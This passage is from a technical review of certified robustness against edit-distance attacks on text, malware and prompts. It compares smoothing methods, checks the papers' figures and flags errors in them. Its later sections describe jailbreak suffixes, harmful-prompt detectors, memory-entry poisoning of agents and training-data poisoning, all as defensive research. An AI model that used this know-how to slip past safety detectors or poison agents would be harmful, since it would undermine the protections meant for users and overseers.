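| Spam-assassin | Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 6 | 6 |
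| LUN | Unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 90.1% | 8 | 7 |

CERT-ED was more accurate than RanMASK on the four datasets with longer texts, and its radius was at least as large even though it covers more kinds of edit. It was also faster, taking 3.3 seconds to certify an IMDB review compared with 13.3 for RanMASK, because its model processed only about a tenth of the words.

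On AG-News, RanMASK was slightly more accurate. Huang and colleagues suggest that masking works better on short texts because it preserves their length and the positions of the remaining words. At a deletion rate of 90%, a 38-word news item keeps about four words. At 99%, about two thirds of its copies are empty, and accuracy falls to 25%, no better than guessing among the four topics.

Even within a dataset, smoothing works better on longer texts. On AG-News at a rate of 90%, the median certificate covers two edits for the shortest quarter of the texts and four for the longest quarter. On IMDB, smoothing at the same rate reduces accuracy by 5.8 points for the shortest quarter and 2.2 points for the longest.

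IMDB does so much worse than Spam-assassin because of the task, not the length of the texts, which is almost the same on average. Many words in a spam message or a news story point to the right label, so a random tenth of them is usually enough. The label of a film review may depend on a few words, such as the "not" in "not worth seeing", and at a 90% deletion rate each of these is missing from nine copies in ten. IMDB's median radius of 2 means the winning label gets only about 70% to 77% of the vote on a typical review. On a typical spam message, it gets at least 97%.

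On text, the median radius is well below the ceiling set by the deletion rate. At a rate of 99%, the ceiling is 68 words, and the median radius is 25 on Spam-assassin, 19 on LUN, 16 on SatNews and 6 on IMDB. Accuracy at that rate is between 84% and 87% on the first three and 68% on IMDB. A better base classifier could therefore increase these radii considerably, but it could barely increase the radius of the median malware file, which is already close to its ceiling.

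### Counting the texts a certificate covers

A radius of six edits and a radius of six substitutions are different guarantees. Huang and colleagues compare them by certified cardinality, the number of distinct inputs that each certificate covers.

Suppose the text is "good film" and the vocabulary contains only these two words. A certificate with a Hamming radius of 1 covers three texts: the original, "film film" and "good good". One with a Levenshtein radius of 1 covers nine: the same three, the two one-word texts that remain after a deletion, and four texts with an inserted word ("good good film", "film good film", "good film good" and "good film film").

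Huang and colleagues assume a realistic vocabulary of about 50,000 words. For a 38-word news item, a Hamming radius of 1 then covers 1.9 million texts and a Levenshtein radius of 1 covers about 3.9 million. Each further edit multiplies the count by hundreds of thousands or millions, so the median certificate on Spam-assassin covers about 10³⁹ texts. But that certificate allows only six edits to a message of about 228 words, less than 3% of its length, and nearly all the texts it covers are nonsense, with random words in random places.

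Large ratios between two certificates can mislead in the same way. On SatNews, CERT-ED's median cardinality is almost 50 million times RanMASK's, but its median radius is 8 instead of 7. One more substitution in a text of that length multiplies the cardinality by about 2.4 million, and insertions and deletions account for the remaining factor of about 20. Cardinality is useful for comparing certificates that cover different types of edits, but the radius gives a much better idea of what an attacker can do.

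### Attacks on the smoothed text classifiers

Huang and colleagues also attacked the text classifiers with five published methods. BERT-Attack and TextFooler replace words, DeepWordBug alters characters within words, and Clare and BAE-I can also insert words. In one example, Clare got a spam message past an unprotected model by inserting two words. CERT-ED had certified that message against up to three edits, so its certificate covers this attack.

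Most of the attacks had no such limit on their edits. At a rate of 90%, CERT-ED labelled 54% of IMDB reviews correctly after TextFooler had attacked them, compared with 8% for the unprotected model and 53% for RanMASK. On SatNews, after BERT-Attack, CERT-ED scored 83%, the unprotected model 51% and RanMASK 75%. CERT-ED did better than RanMASK on all five datasets against the three attacks that replace words or alter characters.

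The results were mixed for Clare and BAE-I, even though only CERT-ED's certificate covers insertions. Against Clare, CERT-ED classified 68% of AG-News items correctly and RanMASK 77%. Against BAE-I on IMDB, the figures were 71% and 82%. CERT-ED's lower accuracy in these two cases may be partly because it is faster. Each attack had ten minutes per text, and running out of time counted as a failed attack. On AG-News, Clare made an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED in that time but only 4,253 to RanMASK, so it attacked CERT-ED much more thoroughly.

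The time limit also sometimes favoured CERT-ED. On SatNews, every Clare attack on either smoothed model ran out of time, so the models' scores of 93% and 91% are their accuracies on unaltered text.

The group also submitted texts that had already fooled the unprotected model. Across both experiments, they report that CERT-ED beat RanMASK in 38 of 50 comparisons, though their tables show 37. Some margins are tiny. On the transferred DeepWordBug texts from IMDB, for example, CERT-ED classified 76.7% correctly and RanMASK 76.5%.

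## Can the certificates be made larger or cheaper?

A single deletion rate cannot suit texts of very different lengths. At a rate of 0.9, a 40-word news item shrinks to about four words, which may be too few to classify. A 1,000-word article keeps about 100, probably more than are needed to classify it. Deleting more of the article would barely affect its classification and would raise its certificate above six words, the maximum for a rate of 0.9. The certificates are also slow to compute, because CERT-ED runs a language model 5,000 times for each text.

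### A deletion rate that grows with length

AdaptDel, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets the deletion rate for a text x of |x| words to

ψ(x) = max(p_lb, 1 − k/|x|).

Here p_lb is the minimum deletion rate, and k is the average number of words that survive in a long text. The value of k is chosen so that a text of average length gets exactly the minimum rate. With p_lb = 0.9 and an average length of 230 words, k is 23. A 1,000-word text has a deletion rate of 0.977, so it also shrinks to about 23 words.

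For texts longer than average, the largest radius AdaptDel can certify is about 3% of the word count, or 29 edits for the 1,000-word text.

Short texts gain nothing from AdaptDel, because its minimum deletion rate makes it treat every text of below-average length exactly as CERT-ED does. Without that minimum, if 23 words survived in every text, a 46-word text would have a deletion rate of 0.5, which is too low to certify even one edit.

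### Why the fixed-rate proof no longer works

The proof of the fixed-rate formula assumes that the original and altered texts have the same deletion rate. Inserting a word makes the text longer, which slightly raises its rate, so the proof does not justify putting each text's own rate into the formula.

That proof pairs each way of deleting words from x with a way of deleting words from the altered text x̄ that leaves the same copy. At a fixed rate, the ratio of the two probabilities is the same for every pair. If the rates are ψ for x and ψ̄ for x̄, the ratio for a copy that keeps i words is

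(ψ̄^|x̄| / ψ^|x|) × ρⁱ, where ρ = ψ(1 − ψ̄) / (ψ̄(1 − ψ)).

The ratio now depends on how many words the copy keeps. If an attacker inserts ten words into the 1,000-word text, a copy that keeps 13 words becomes 0.88 times as likely as before, and one that keeps 33 becomes 0.72 times as likely. At a fixed rate of 0.977, the ratio would be 0.79 for both.

The vote on x doesn't show which copies received the top label, so the proof must cover the worst case. Huang and colleagues write the search for that case as a knapsack problem, as Chen and colleagues did for prompts. Each item is one way of deleting words from x, its weight is its probability under x, and its value is the probability of its partner under x̄.

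All items that keep the same number of words have the same ratio of value to weight, so a greedy method finds the answer. If the altered text is longer, the worst-case classifier gives the top label to the longest copies first, because these lose the most probability. If the altered text is shorter, it starts with the shortest copies. The problem is "bounded" because only a limited number of items keep any given number of words. The greedy method may stop slightly short of the required weight, which can only make the guarantee more conservative.

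Allowing for the change of rate makes the certificate only slightly weaker than a fixed-rate certificate at the text's own rate, and the proof is now valid. If the top label has 95% of the vote on the 1,000-word text, ten insertions can reduce it to about 75.1%, compared with 75.3% if the rate had stayed at 0.977. Ten substitutions, which do not change the length, can reduce it to 74.2%.

### Finding the radius

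The bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and of their longest common subsequence. For each radius r, the algorithm tries every way to divide r edits into insertions, deletions and substitutions. Each division determines the three lengths, from which the algorithm computes the lowest possible share for the top label and the highest possible share for a rival. It stops at the first radius where the top label might not win.

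Six edits can be divided in 28 ways and 29 edits in 465, so this step takes less than 5% of the running time. If the deletion rate depended on the words themselves, every possible altered text would need a separate check.

The main algorithm, as printed by Huang and colleagues, mistakenly returns the first radius at which the check fails, although they correctly state in the text that the answer is the previous radius. Anyone who follows the printed version will claim a radius that is one edit too large.

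The published results do not seem to have this problem. One experiment on Spam-assassin used a minimum rate of 0.5, so texts of below-average length cannot have a certificate for even one edit. The smoothed classifier labelled 98% of messages correctly, but the mean radius was 0.53 and at least half of the messages had a radius of zero. The printed algorithm would have given nearly every correctly labelled message a radius of at least 1.

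### Tuning the rate for each length

AdaptDel+ replaces the formula for the rate with one chosen from data. Huang and colleagues group texts by length, with 4 groups for Spam-assassin and 17 for Yelp, and look for the best number of surviving words in each group. For each candidate number, they certify 50 to 200 training texts and find the largest radius at which certified accuracy stays above 75%, or above 40% for Yelp, where the task is harder. This tuning takes 8 to 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor, but the user does it only once.

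The deletion rate can jump at the boundary between two length groups. Suppose an average of 10 words are kept in texts of up to 229 words, and 15 in longer ones. Inserting one word into a 229-word text could then reduce a 99% vote to about 74%, because the copies become longer. Without the jump, the vote could fall only to about 95%. The certificate remains valid because the algorithm uses the true rate on each side, but texts near a boundary get smaller radii.

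### How much larger the certificates become

Huang and colleagues compared both versions with CERT-ED at a deletion rate of 90%. On Yelp, the one new dataset, the classifier predicts a review's rating from one to five stars. A text that the classifier mislabels counts as having a radius of zero.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy: CERT-ED | Accuracy: AdaptDel | Accuracy: AdaptDel+ | Mean radius: CERT-ED | Mean radius: AdaptDel | Mean radius: AdaptDel+ |
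|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 134 | 58.6% | 57.0% | 56.2% | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 231 | 88.3% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 97.8% | 97.7% | 96.9% | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
| LUN | 270 | 98.2% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

The reported average gain in mean radius, over 50%, combines very different results. AdaptDel increases the radius by 14% to 32%. AdaptDel+ more than doubles it on Spam-assassin and LUN, but adds only 18% on IMDB and almost nothing on Yelp.

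The paper also reports that the median certified cardinality grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, but on Spam-assassin it grew by 34, from about 10³⁹ texts to 10⁷³. Each extra edit multiplies the count by roughly a million, so the median certificate there grew from 6 edits to 11 or 12. On LUN it grew from 6 to about 11. AdaptDel without the tuning improved the certificates of long texts but left both medians at about 6, because at least half of the texts are probably shorter than average and so keep the same deletion rate as before.

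Huang and colleagues report an accuracy loss of 0 to 2%. This is true of AdaptDel, but AdaptDel+ lost 2.4 percentage points on Yelp and 3.1 on LUN, where the share of wrong labels rose from 1.8% to 4.9%.

Much of the gain from AdaptDel+ comes from deleting more words. When Huang and colleagues raised AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate from 90% to 95%, the mean radius reached 11.6 on Spam-assassin with 97.7% accuracy, and 9.6 on LUN with 96.2%. These results are close to those of AdaptDel+ and were obtained without tuning. CERT-ED could also use a rate of 95%, which would raise the largest radius it can certify from 6 edits to 13, so comparing AdaptDel+ with CERT-ED at 90% exaggerates the value of adapting to length.

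AdaptDel's larger certificates did not make it harder to attack in practice. In a test on 200 IMDB reviews, it labelled 48.5% correctly after the word-replacement attack TextFooler, compared with 53% for CERT-ED, a difference within the margin of error. FreeLB, a form of adversarial training, scored only 10% against TextFooler but did better than both smoothed models against Clare, which can also insert words.

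### How many copies a certificate needs

AdaptDel+ takes about two seconds to certify a text, compared with three to five for CERT-ED and nine to fifteen for the masking method RanMASK. It is faster because the language model processes shorter copies of the text, but it still needs 5,000 copies.

Many texts need far fewer copies. If all n copies agree, the lower confidence limit on the winning class's vote share is α^(1/n). With two classes, a deletion rate of 0.9 and α = 0.05, a radius of 5 needs only 32 unanimous copies, and the maximum radius of 6 needs 94. Disagreement raises the number. If the true vote share is 98%, the user needs nearly 600 copies for an even chance of certifying a radius of 6.

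Certifying the last edit below the ceiling can take many more copies. At the 99.5% rate that Huang and colleagues used for malware in their earlier work, about 930 unanimous copies certify 137 byte edits, but certifying 138 takes more than 4,200. A user who needs only a fixed, modest radius can therefore avoid most of the sampling by choosing the number of copies in advance. Zargarbashi and colleagues also mention statistical methods that reduce the computation needed for smoothing by stopping sampling as soon as the answer is clear.

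### Certifying in a single run

Another approach is to avoid sampling. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) describes LipsLev, which certifies a text with one run of the model. Massena and colleagues used the Lipschitz method for segmentation, and LipsLev extends it to text.

The margin is the top label's score minus a rival label's score. If one edit can change the margin by at most G, the top label is safe against up to margin/G edits, rounded down. With a margin of 2.3 and G = 1, the certificate covers two edits.

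The difficulty lies in finding G. LipsLev works on single characters, which the network first converts into vectors. Levenshtein distance does not apply to sequences of vectors, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a generalization of it, the ERP distance. Inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, and replacing one vector with another costs the length of the difference between them. They then bound how much each layer can increase this distance:

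- The first layer turns each character edit into a change of limited size, at most the longest vector or the largest difference between two vectors.
- The convolutional layer slides a window of, for example, ten characters along the text. An edit affects only the windows that contain it. An insertion also shifts the later outputs, but the ERP distance ignores shifts.
- The last layer adds up the outputs at all positions and computes the scores, so its effect depends on how much the weights for two labels differ.

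Multiplying these limits gives G. Networks with standard training have a very large G. In tests on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, it ranged from 129 to 2,850, and none of the networks' labels could be certified. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer by its own limit during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. This lowered accuracy from between 86% and 89% to between 63% and 67%. Always guessing the more common label would score 56%.

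On AG-News, their best network was 74.8% accurate, with certified accuracy of 38.8% against one character edit and 13.9% against two. They also tried every possible one-character edit and found that the network withstood all of them on 62.1% of the texts, so the Lipschitz bound fails to certify more than a third of the texts on which the network is robust. Certified accuracy was much higher on long news articles in a fake-news dataset, at 76% against two edits and 4% against ten.

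Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that LipsLev took 0.01 seconds or less for nearly every kind of text they tried. They describe it as four to seven orders of magnitude faster than exhaustive search and a method that bounds the network's outputs layer by layer, but their running times imply that it was roughly 900 to 160,000 times faster, or three to five orders of magnitude. The comparison does not include smoothing.

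Smoothing gives much stronger certificates. Any one-character edit amounts to at most two word edits, because at worst it splits a word or joins two. CERT-ED's median certificate on AG-News covers two word edits, so at least half of the news items are safe against any one-character edit, and the smoothed model is 93% accurate. Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that RS-Del can use any base classifier. LipsLev is limited to small convolutional networks, and even adding layers made it less accurate. Like the method for segmentation, it excludes transformers, the design behind modern language models. Those models also usually merge characters into tokens first, and one changed character can alter several tokens.

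LipsLev's guarantee is certain and takes almost no time to compute. The method could suit a simple filter that handles a great many texts, if lower accuracy is acceptable.

### A cheap stand-in for the full certificate

Zargarbashi and colleagues keep the smoothed classifier but run the full certificate only while setting up the system. Afterwards, they use a proxy test that needs much less computation. It makes one randomly perturbed copy of the input and approves the prediction as robust if the base classifier's score for the predicted label is above a threshold λ.

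The user sets λ as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred clean inputs of the kind the system will receive. They do not need labels.
2. Run the full certificate on each of them for the chosen radius.
3. Make one random copy of each input and record its score.
4. Choose the lowest λ at which few enough inputs pass the proxy without having a full certificate.

No edit within the radius can change the label of an input with a full certificate, so approving that input is always safe. Only the other inputs can lead to a false approval, where the proxy approves a prediction that an attacker has changed. The method aims to keep the share of false approvals among all inputs at or below α, which is 5% in the main experiments. The limit in step 4 must be stricter than α because an attacker's edits may also make the proxy more likely to approve.

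On ImageNet, this reduces the number of model runs from 2,000 to 51, 50 of them to choose the label. The user can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy abstains. At a radius of 0.14, the combined procedure takes 829 runs on average.

For text, Zargarbashi and colleagues used CERT-ED as the full certificate on AG-News. The full certificate covers every kind of edit, and they present the proxy as covering insertions only:

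| Edits | Full certificate | Approved by the proxy | Approved without a full certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% | 3.3% |

The proxy keeps most of the coverage for one edit but loses it quickly for more edits, even though it has to handle fewer kinds of attack.

The guarantee for insertions also rests on a mistake about the direction of the edits. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that inserting r words can multiply the chance of approval by at most 1/p_delʳ. That limit holds for deletions but not for insertions, because an inserted word allows copies that the original text could not produce. Suppose the proxy approves exactly the copies that contain the word "excellent". A text without that word has no chance of approval, but inserting it raises the chance to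 one in ten at p_del = 0.9, and no multiplier can bound an increase from zero.

A valid limit for insertions follows from the same data. With probability p_delʳ, a copy loses all the inserted words and looks like a copy of the original. In the worst case, the proxy approves every other copy. This matters only for texts without a full certificate, so if their share is u, the false-approval rate is at most

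p_delʳ × (p_delʳ × α) + (1 − p_delʳ) × u.

The reported figures fit a deletion rate of 0.9. At that rate, the limit is 5.1% for one insertion, so the main result hardly changes. But the limit rises to 13% for three insertions and 37% for five, far above the intended 5%. The original 5% limit holds for attackers who delete words.

### What an average guarantee gives up

Even with the right limit, a guarantee on average is much weaker than one for each input. The 5% is a share of all inputs, including those the proxy rejects. At five edits, the proxy approves 4.5% of the news items, and 3.3% of all the items are approved without a full certificate. Nearly three quarters of the approvals therefore lack a full certificate, compared with about 6% at one edit. Some of the uncertified labels may still be stable, but the user cannot tell which.

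The errors can also fall mostly on certain kinds of input. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.12, about 6% of approvals lacked a full certificate. The rate was 12% for cats and deer but 4% for ships.

The original inputs must also resemble those used to set the threshold. The attacker may alter each input, but must not choose which inputs the system receives. This assumption is reasonable for photographs from a fixed camera, but much less so for spam or malware, where attackers write the originals. They can look for a message that the proxy wrongly approves and send it thousands of times. A full certificate does not depend on where the message came from.

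Repeated attempts are also a problem, because the proxy decides from one random copy. If an altered text has a 5% chance of approval, an attacker who submits it ten times has about a 40% chance of getting it through at least once.

Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy for tasks where a small share of errors is tolerable, such as checking large datasets, monitoring a system's robustness over time, or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

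## What does resistance to a few edits leave unprotected?

An edit-distance certificate covers every text or file within a few edits of the input, even if those edits change its meaning. Attackers often change far more words or bytes than the certified number, and the certificate offers no guarantee against those larger changes.

### One word can change the right answer

Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". If a sentiment classifier labels "He likes cat" positive with a certified radius of 1, it must also label "He hates cat" positive, which is wrong. The certificate is still valid because it guarantees only that the label stays the same.

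If two texts are d edits apart and a classifier correctly gives them different labels, their certified radii can add up to at most d − 1. Otherwise, some text on a shortest path of edits between them would lie within both certified radii and need two labels. For "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", d is 1, so a classifier that gets both right cannot certify either against even one edit.

Edit distance can also be large when the meaning hardly changes. "Cats are his favourite animals" means much the same as "He likes cat", but the two sentences have no words in common and are five edits apart. Attackers can use language models to rewrite whole sentences this way. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their AdaptDel paper that edit distance is only a syntactic stand-in for attacks that preserve meaning.

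One remedy is to certify only against swaps between synonyms. Jia and colleagues did this in 2019 by bounding a network's outputs layer by layer. In 2020, Ye, Gong and Liu instead used randomized smoothing. Their method, SAFER, replaces words with random synonyms and takes a vote over the resulting predictions. A synonym certificate for "He likes cat" can cover "He loves cat" without covering "He hates cat".

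Such a certificate can allow many swaps. If two synonyms have the same list of possible replacements, swapping one for the other does not change the random copies. If each new word shares 90% of its replacements with the old one, five swaps can change the label's share by at most 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percentage points, so a vote above 91% is enough for the certificate.

But somebody has to supply the list of synonyms, and a fixed list can't account for context. "Cheap" and "inexpensive" are interchangeable when describing a hotel room but not a joke. Attackers also don't have to keep to the list, and Huang and colleagues note that a single inserted word is enough to put a text outside the certificate. Synonym certificates address the problem of meaning by excluding most of the edits that made edit distance attractive.

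The other remedy is to use edit-distance certificates where labels rarely depend on one word, as with most spam and unreliable news. CERT-ED's certificates are also larger there than on film reviews. Huang and colleagues add that attackers have more reason to target spam and news classifiers.

For most inputs, a few edits don't change the correct label, but for some they do. For example, changing one account number can make a genuine payment request fraudulent. If the two versions differ by at most six edits, a filter that certifies the genuine request to a radius of 6 has to give both the same label.

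For malware, the risk depends on which label is certified. Changing a few bytes may break a malicious program, but still labeling the broken file malicious does little harm. Huang and colleagues accept that their certificates cover many such files, because nobody has a good way to specify which altered files still work. A certified "benign" label is more worrying because a few changed bytes could make a harmless program harmful, for example by changing the address it sends data to. The certificate would then guarantee the wrong label.

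Chen and colleagues try to measure this limit for harmful prompts. They define K as the smallest number of tokens whose information an attacker must remove before the request stops being harmful. If a request is harmful only because it names both an action and a target, K is 2. A detector that always judges the meaning correctly can have a radius of at most K − 1. A detector can have a larger radius only if it wrongly keeps flagging the prompt after the harmful meaning is gone.

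On short requests, the best certificates came close to this limit. Chen and colleagues then repeated each request five times within one prompt, which raised the average limit from 2.1 tokens to 14.6. With a mechanism that replaced a quarter of the tokens, the average certified radius rose only to 6.6. The noise sometimes replaces all the important tokens at once, and they estimated that this alone would have limited the radius to about 8. For longer texts, the noise can therefore restrict the radius more than the meaning does.

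### Attacks larger than the radius

Inserting 100,000 bytes into a program counts as 100,000 edits, even though an attacker may be able to do it in one step. Some of the attacks on RS-Del changed thousands or millions of bytes, while a typical certificate covered changes of up to 137 bytes.

Huang and colleagues argue that edit distance is still a reasonable measure of an attacker's effort because many attacks make small changes one after another, so the distance grows roughly in line with the number of steps. That is fair for those attacks, but adding a large block can take hardly more effort than adding a small one.

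Their other argument relies on YARA, a tool that security companies use to recognise malware with hand-written rules. Huang and colleagues ran a commercial set of these rules on a sample of files from VTFeed and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. They infer that an attacker could evade most of the rules by editing fewer than 128 bytes.

This shows that small edits can matter against a common type of detector, but not how many edits an attacker needs against a neural network. A file may also match several rules, and the program may need the bytes that trigger them. The comparison with the certificates is also only rough, because the 137-byte radius comes from the other dataset, Sleipnir2. On VTFeed, the largest reported median radius was 68 bytes.

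Smoothing gives no general protection outside the radius, where it weakened some attacks and strengthened others. There is little evidence of how much it helps inside the radius, because the only two attacks small enough for a 137-byte certificate, both of which edit file headers, rarely succeeded even without smoothing. Huang and colleagues describe certification against changes of thousands or millions of bytes as an open challenge.

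The case is stronger for text, where some effective attacks change only a few words. CERT-ED's certificate covered one such attack, which inserted two words into a spam message.

### What counts as one edit

A radius means little without its unit. CERT-ED counts words, which it separates at spaces, even though the language model inside it splits text into different tokens. The same change can have very different sizes in characters and in words:

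| Change | Character edits | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| "good" to "g00d" | 2 | 1 |
| "good" to "dreadful" | 7 | 1 |
| "not good" to "good" | 4 | 1 |
| "notable" to "not able" | 1 | 2 |

A guarantee against more edits can be weaker if each edit is smaller. With the same GPT-4o detector, Chen and colleagues certified an average of 2.02 token substitutions with one mechanism and 3.84 character substitutions with another. Many words have more than four letters, so replacing just one word can exceed the average character guarantee.

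For programs, the unit of an edit may be a byte or a whole machine instruction. Huang and colleagues suggest applying random deletion to the list of system calls a program makes while it runs, where the unit would be one call. The certificate covers a change only if the number of edits, counted in that certificate's unit, is within the radius.

If the unit were a whole section of a program, inserting a large block as a new section would count as one edit, but a program may have only ten sections. At a deletion rate of 90%, 35% of the random copies would then be empty, and the rest would usually contain only one or two sections. Lowering the rate to 60% would limit the radius to one section at most.

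*SMSR* (2026) uses a coarse unit of this kind for AI agents that keep a memory between sessions, counting a whole memory entry as one edit, however long it is. The agent stores text entries and retrieves those most similar to each new query, so an entry planted in one session can affect a different user later. The method adapts Levine and Feizi's masking argument to an attacker who controls a limited number of the entries that the agent might retrieve.

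### What a defender can conclude

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. Researchers running a benchmark know that the inputs are clean and what the correct labels are, but a defender in practice knows neither, and altered inputs and wrong labels can also have certificates. They conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a defender can act on.

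This goes too far if the defender has some other reason to believe that nobody made more than b edits. The defender can then act only on labels certified to radius b and abstain on all other inputs. An attacker who stays within b edits can still cause abstentions, but the original input would almost certainly have received any wrong label the defender acts on.

Certified accuracy is also useful when nobody knows which inputs an attacker has altered. On Sleipnir2, RS-Del would still label at least about 91% of the test files correctly if attackers changed up to 128 bytes in every file. A defender who applies this figure to other files has to assume that they resemble the test files.

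Both replies depend on a limit on the number of edits, which has to come from something other than the certificate. Some applications impose one, for instance by letting outsiders fill in only one short field of a form, but a malware author can usually change as much of a file as they like.

A missing certificate is not evidence of an attack, because SegCertify abstains on 7% of the pixels in ordinary street scenes. But an attacker may also cause abstentions on purpose, so it makes sense to check the input in some other way.

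Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend that only trusted users see them. The guarantee still holds if an attacker sees the certificate. Huang and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker knows the model and the whole certification procedure. Publishing the radius can only help an attacker find attacks outside the certified neighbourhood.

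Cullen and colleagues worry more broadly about what they call security theatre. People who hear that a model has a guarantee may stop using other protections, even though the guarantee covers only one type of change. They accept that partial protection still improves security, but think false confidence is likely to undo the benefit. They compare this with privacy guarantees that became advertising material, but give no evidence about how users of certified models behave. The worry is a good reason to state the unit, the radius and the permitted edits alongside any claim of robustness, but not a reason to stop certifying models.

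### Checking a prompt

For language models, the most practical certificates concern a yes-or-no judgement: is this prompt harmful?

In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a method called erase-and-check, which needs no random sampling. To defend against text appended to a prompt, it removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. A safety detector checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the system rejects the prompt if the detector flags any of them. If an attacker appended at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request, so the system rejects the altered prompt whenever the detector would have flagged the original.

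With d = 20, this takes 21 checks. If the added tokens could be anywhere, the system would have to try every combination. Allowing for three added tokens in a 100-token prompt would take 166,751 checks. Each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a harmless prompt.

Chen and colleagues instead used random masking and replacement. Their best detector got certificates of about two tokens, and only with a very low threshold for calling a prompt harmful. They point out that the radius for text added at the end can be infinite if the mechanism hides everything after a fixed opening, because the added text never reaches the detector. But adding "answer by refusing and explaining why this is dangerous" can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and such a detector would give both the same label.

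These certificates protect the detector's judgement. They don't help if the detector misses a harmful prompt in its original form, and they guarantee nothing about what the language model writes. Chen and colleagues also state that their certificates do not cover inserted or deleted tokens in general.

### Certifying what a model writes

One could instead have a human or automatic judge decide whether each reply is safe, and certify the probability of a safe reply. Chen and colleagues describe this option but expect it to be difficult in practice, as it would be with masking. A detector can reject a prompt after flagging only a few of thousands of random copies, but a user who gets one reply needs that reply to be safe. If the mechanism masks each token with probability β and an attacker changes d tokens, the certificate can guarantee a safe reply with probability at most βᵈ. To guarantee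 99% after a single changed token, the mechanism would have to mask 99% of the prompt, leaving almost nothing to answer.

They also mention a narrower certificate, which guarantees that the model is unlikely to begin its reply with "sure". Many attacks try to produce that word, but the certificate gives no protection against those that don't.

Certifying the exact text of a reply is harder still. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, so harmless differences in wording can prevent any one reply from getting a majority. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) argues that certification has to be reformulated for models that generate one token at a time.

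Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain that certifying each token separately does not work because a certificate for the tenth token, for example, assumes that the first nine stay the same. If an attacker changes the third, the model generates the rest from a different prefix, and the later certificates no longer apply.

Stability and validity are separate goals. Stability means that no token changes, which matters in laboratory instructions where 2.3 grams must not become 2.2. Validity means that the model cannot produce a specified harmful output, although the wording of its replies may change. Validity is often more useful, since it rarely matters whether a reply begins with "You" or "To".

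Their guarantees cover changes to the training data but not to the prompt. They divide the data into separate parts, train a model on each part, and let the models vote on the next token, so changing one training example can affect only one model. Suppose 60 of 100 models vote for one token, 30 for another and 10 for a harmful one. Changing 14 examples cannot change the winning token, and changing 24 cannot make the harmful token win.

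Ghitu and Wicker certified that an agent's tool calls, the instructions it sends to other software, would stay valid if up to 0.5% of the training data were changed. For models trained on human preferences, they certified that the first eight tokens of a reply would stay the same. The main practical problem is speed, because generating a reply requires running many models.

Similar voting can protect a model that answers from retrieved documents. Ghitu and Wicker describe a 2024 method by Xiang and colleagues in which the model processes each document separately. The method then combines the answers using their most frequent keywords or the probabilities of the next token. A few corrupted documents can then influence only a few votes, but the method does not protect against changes to the user's question.
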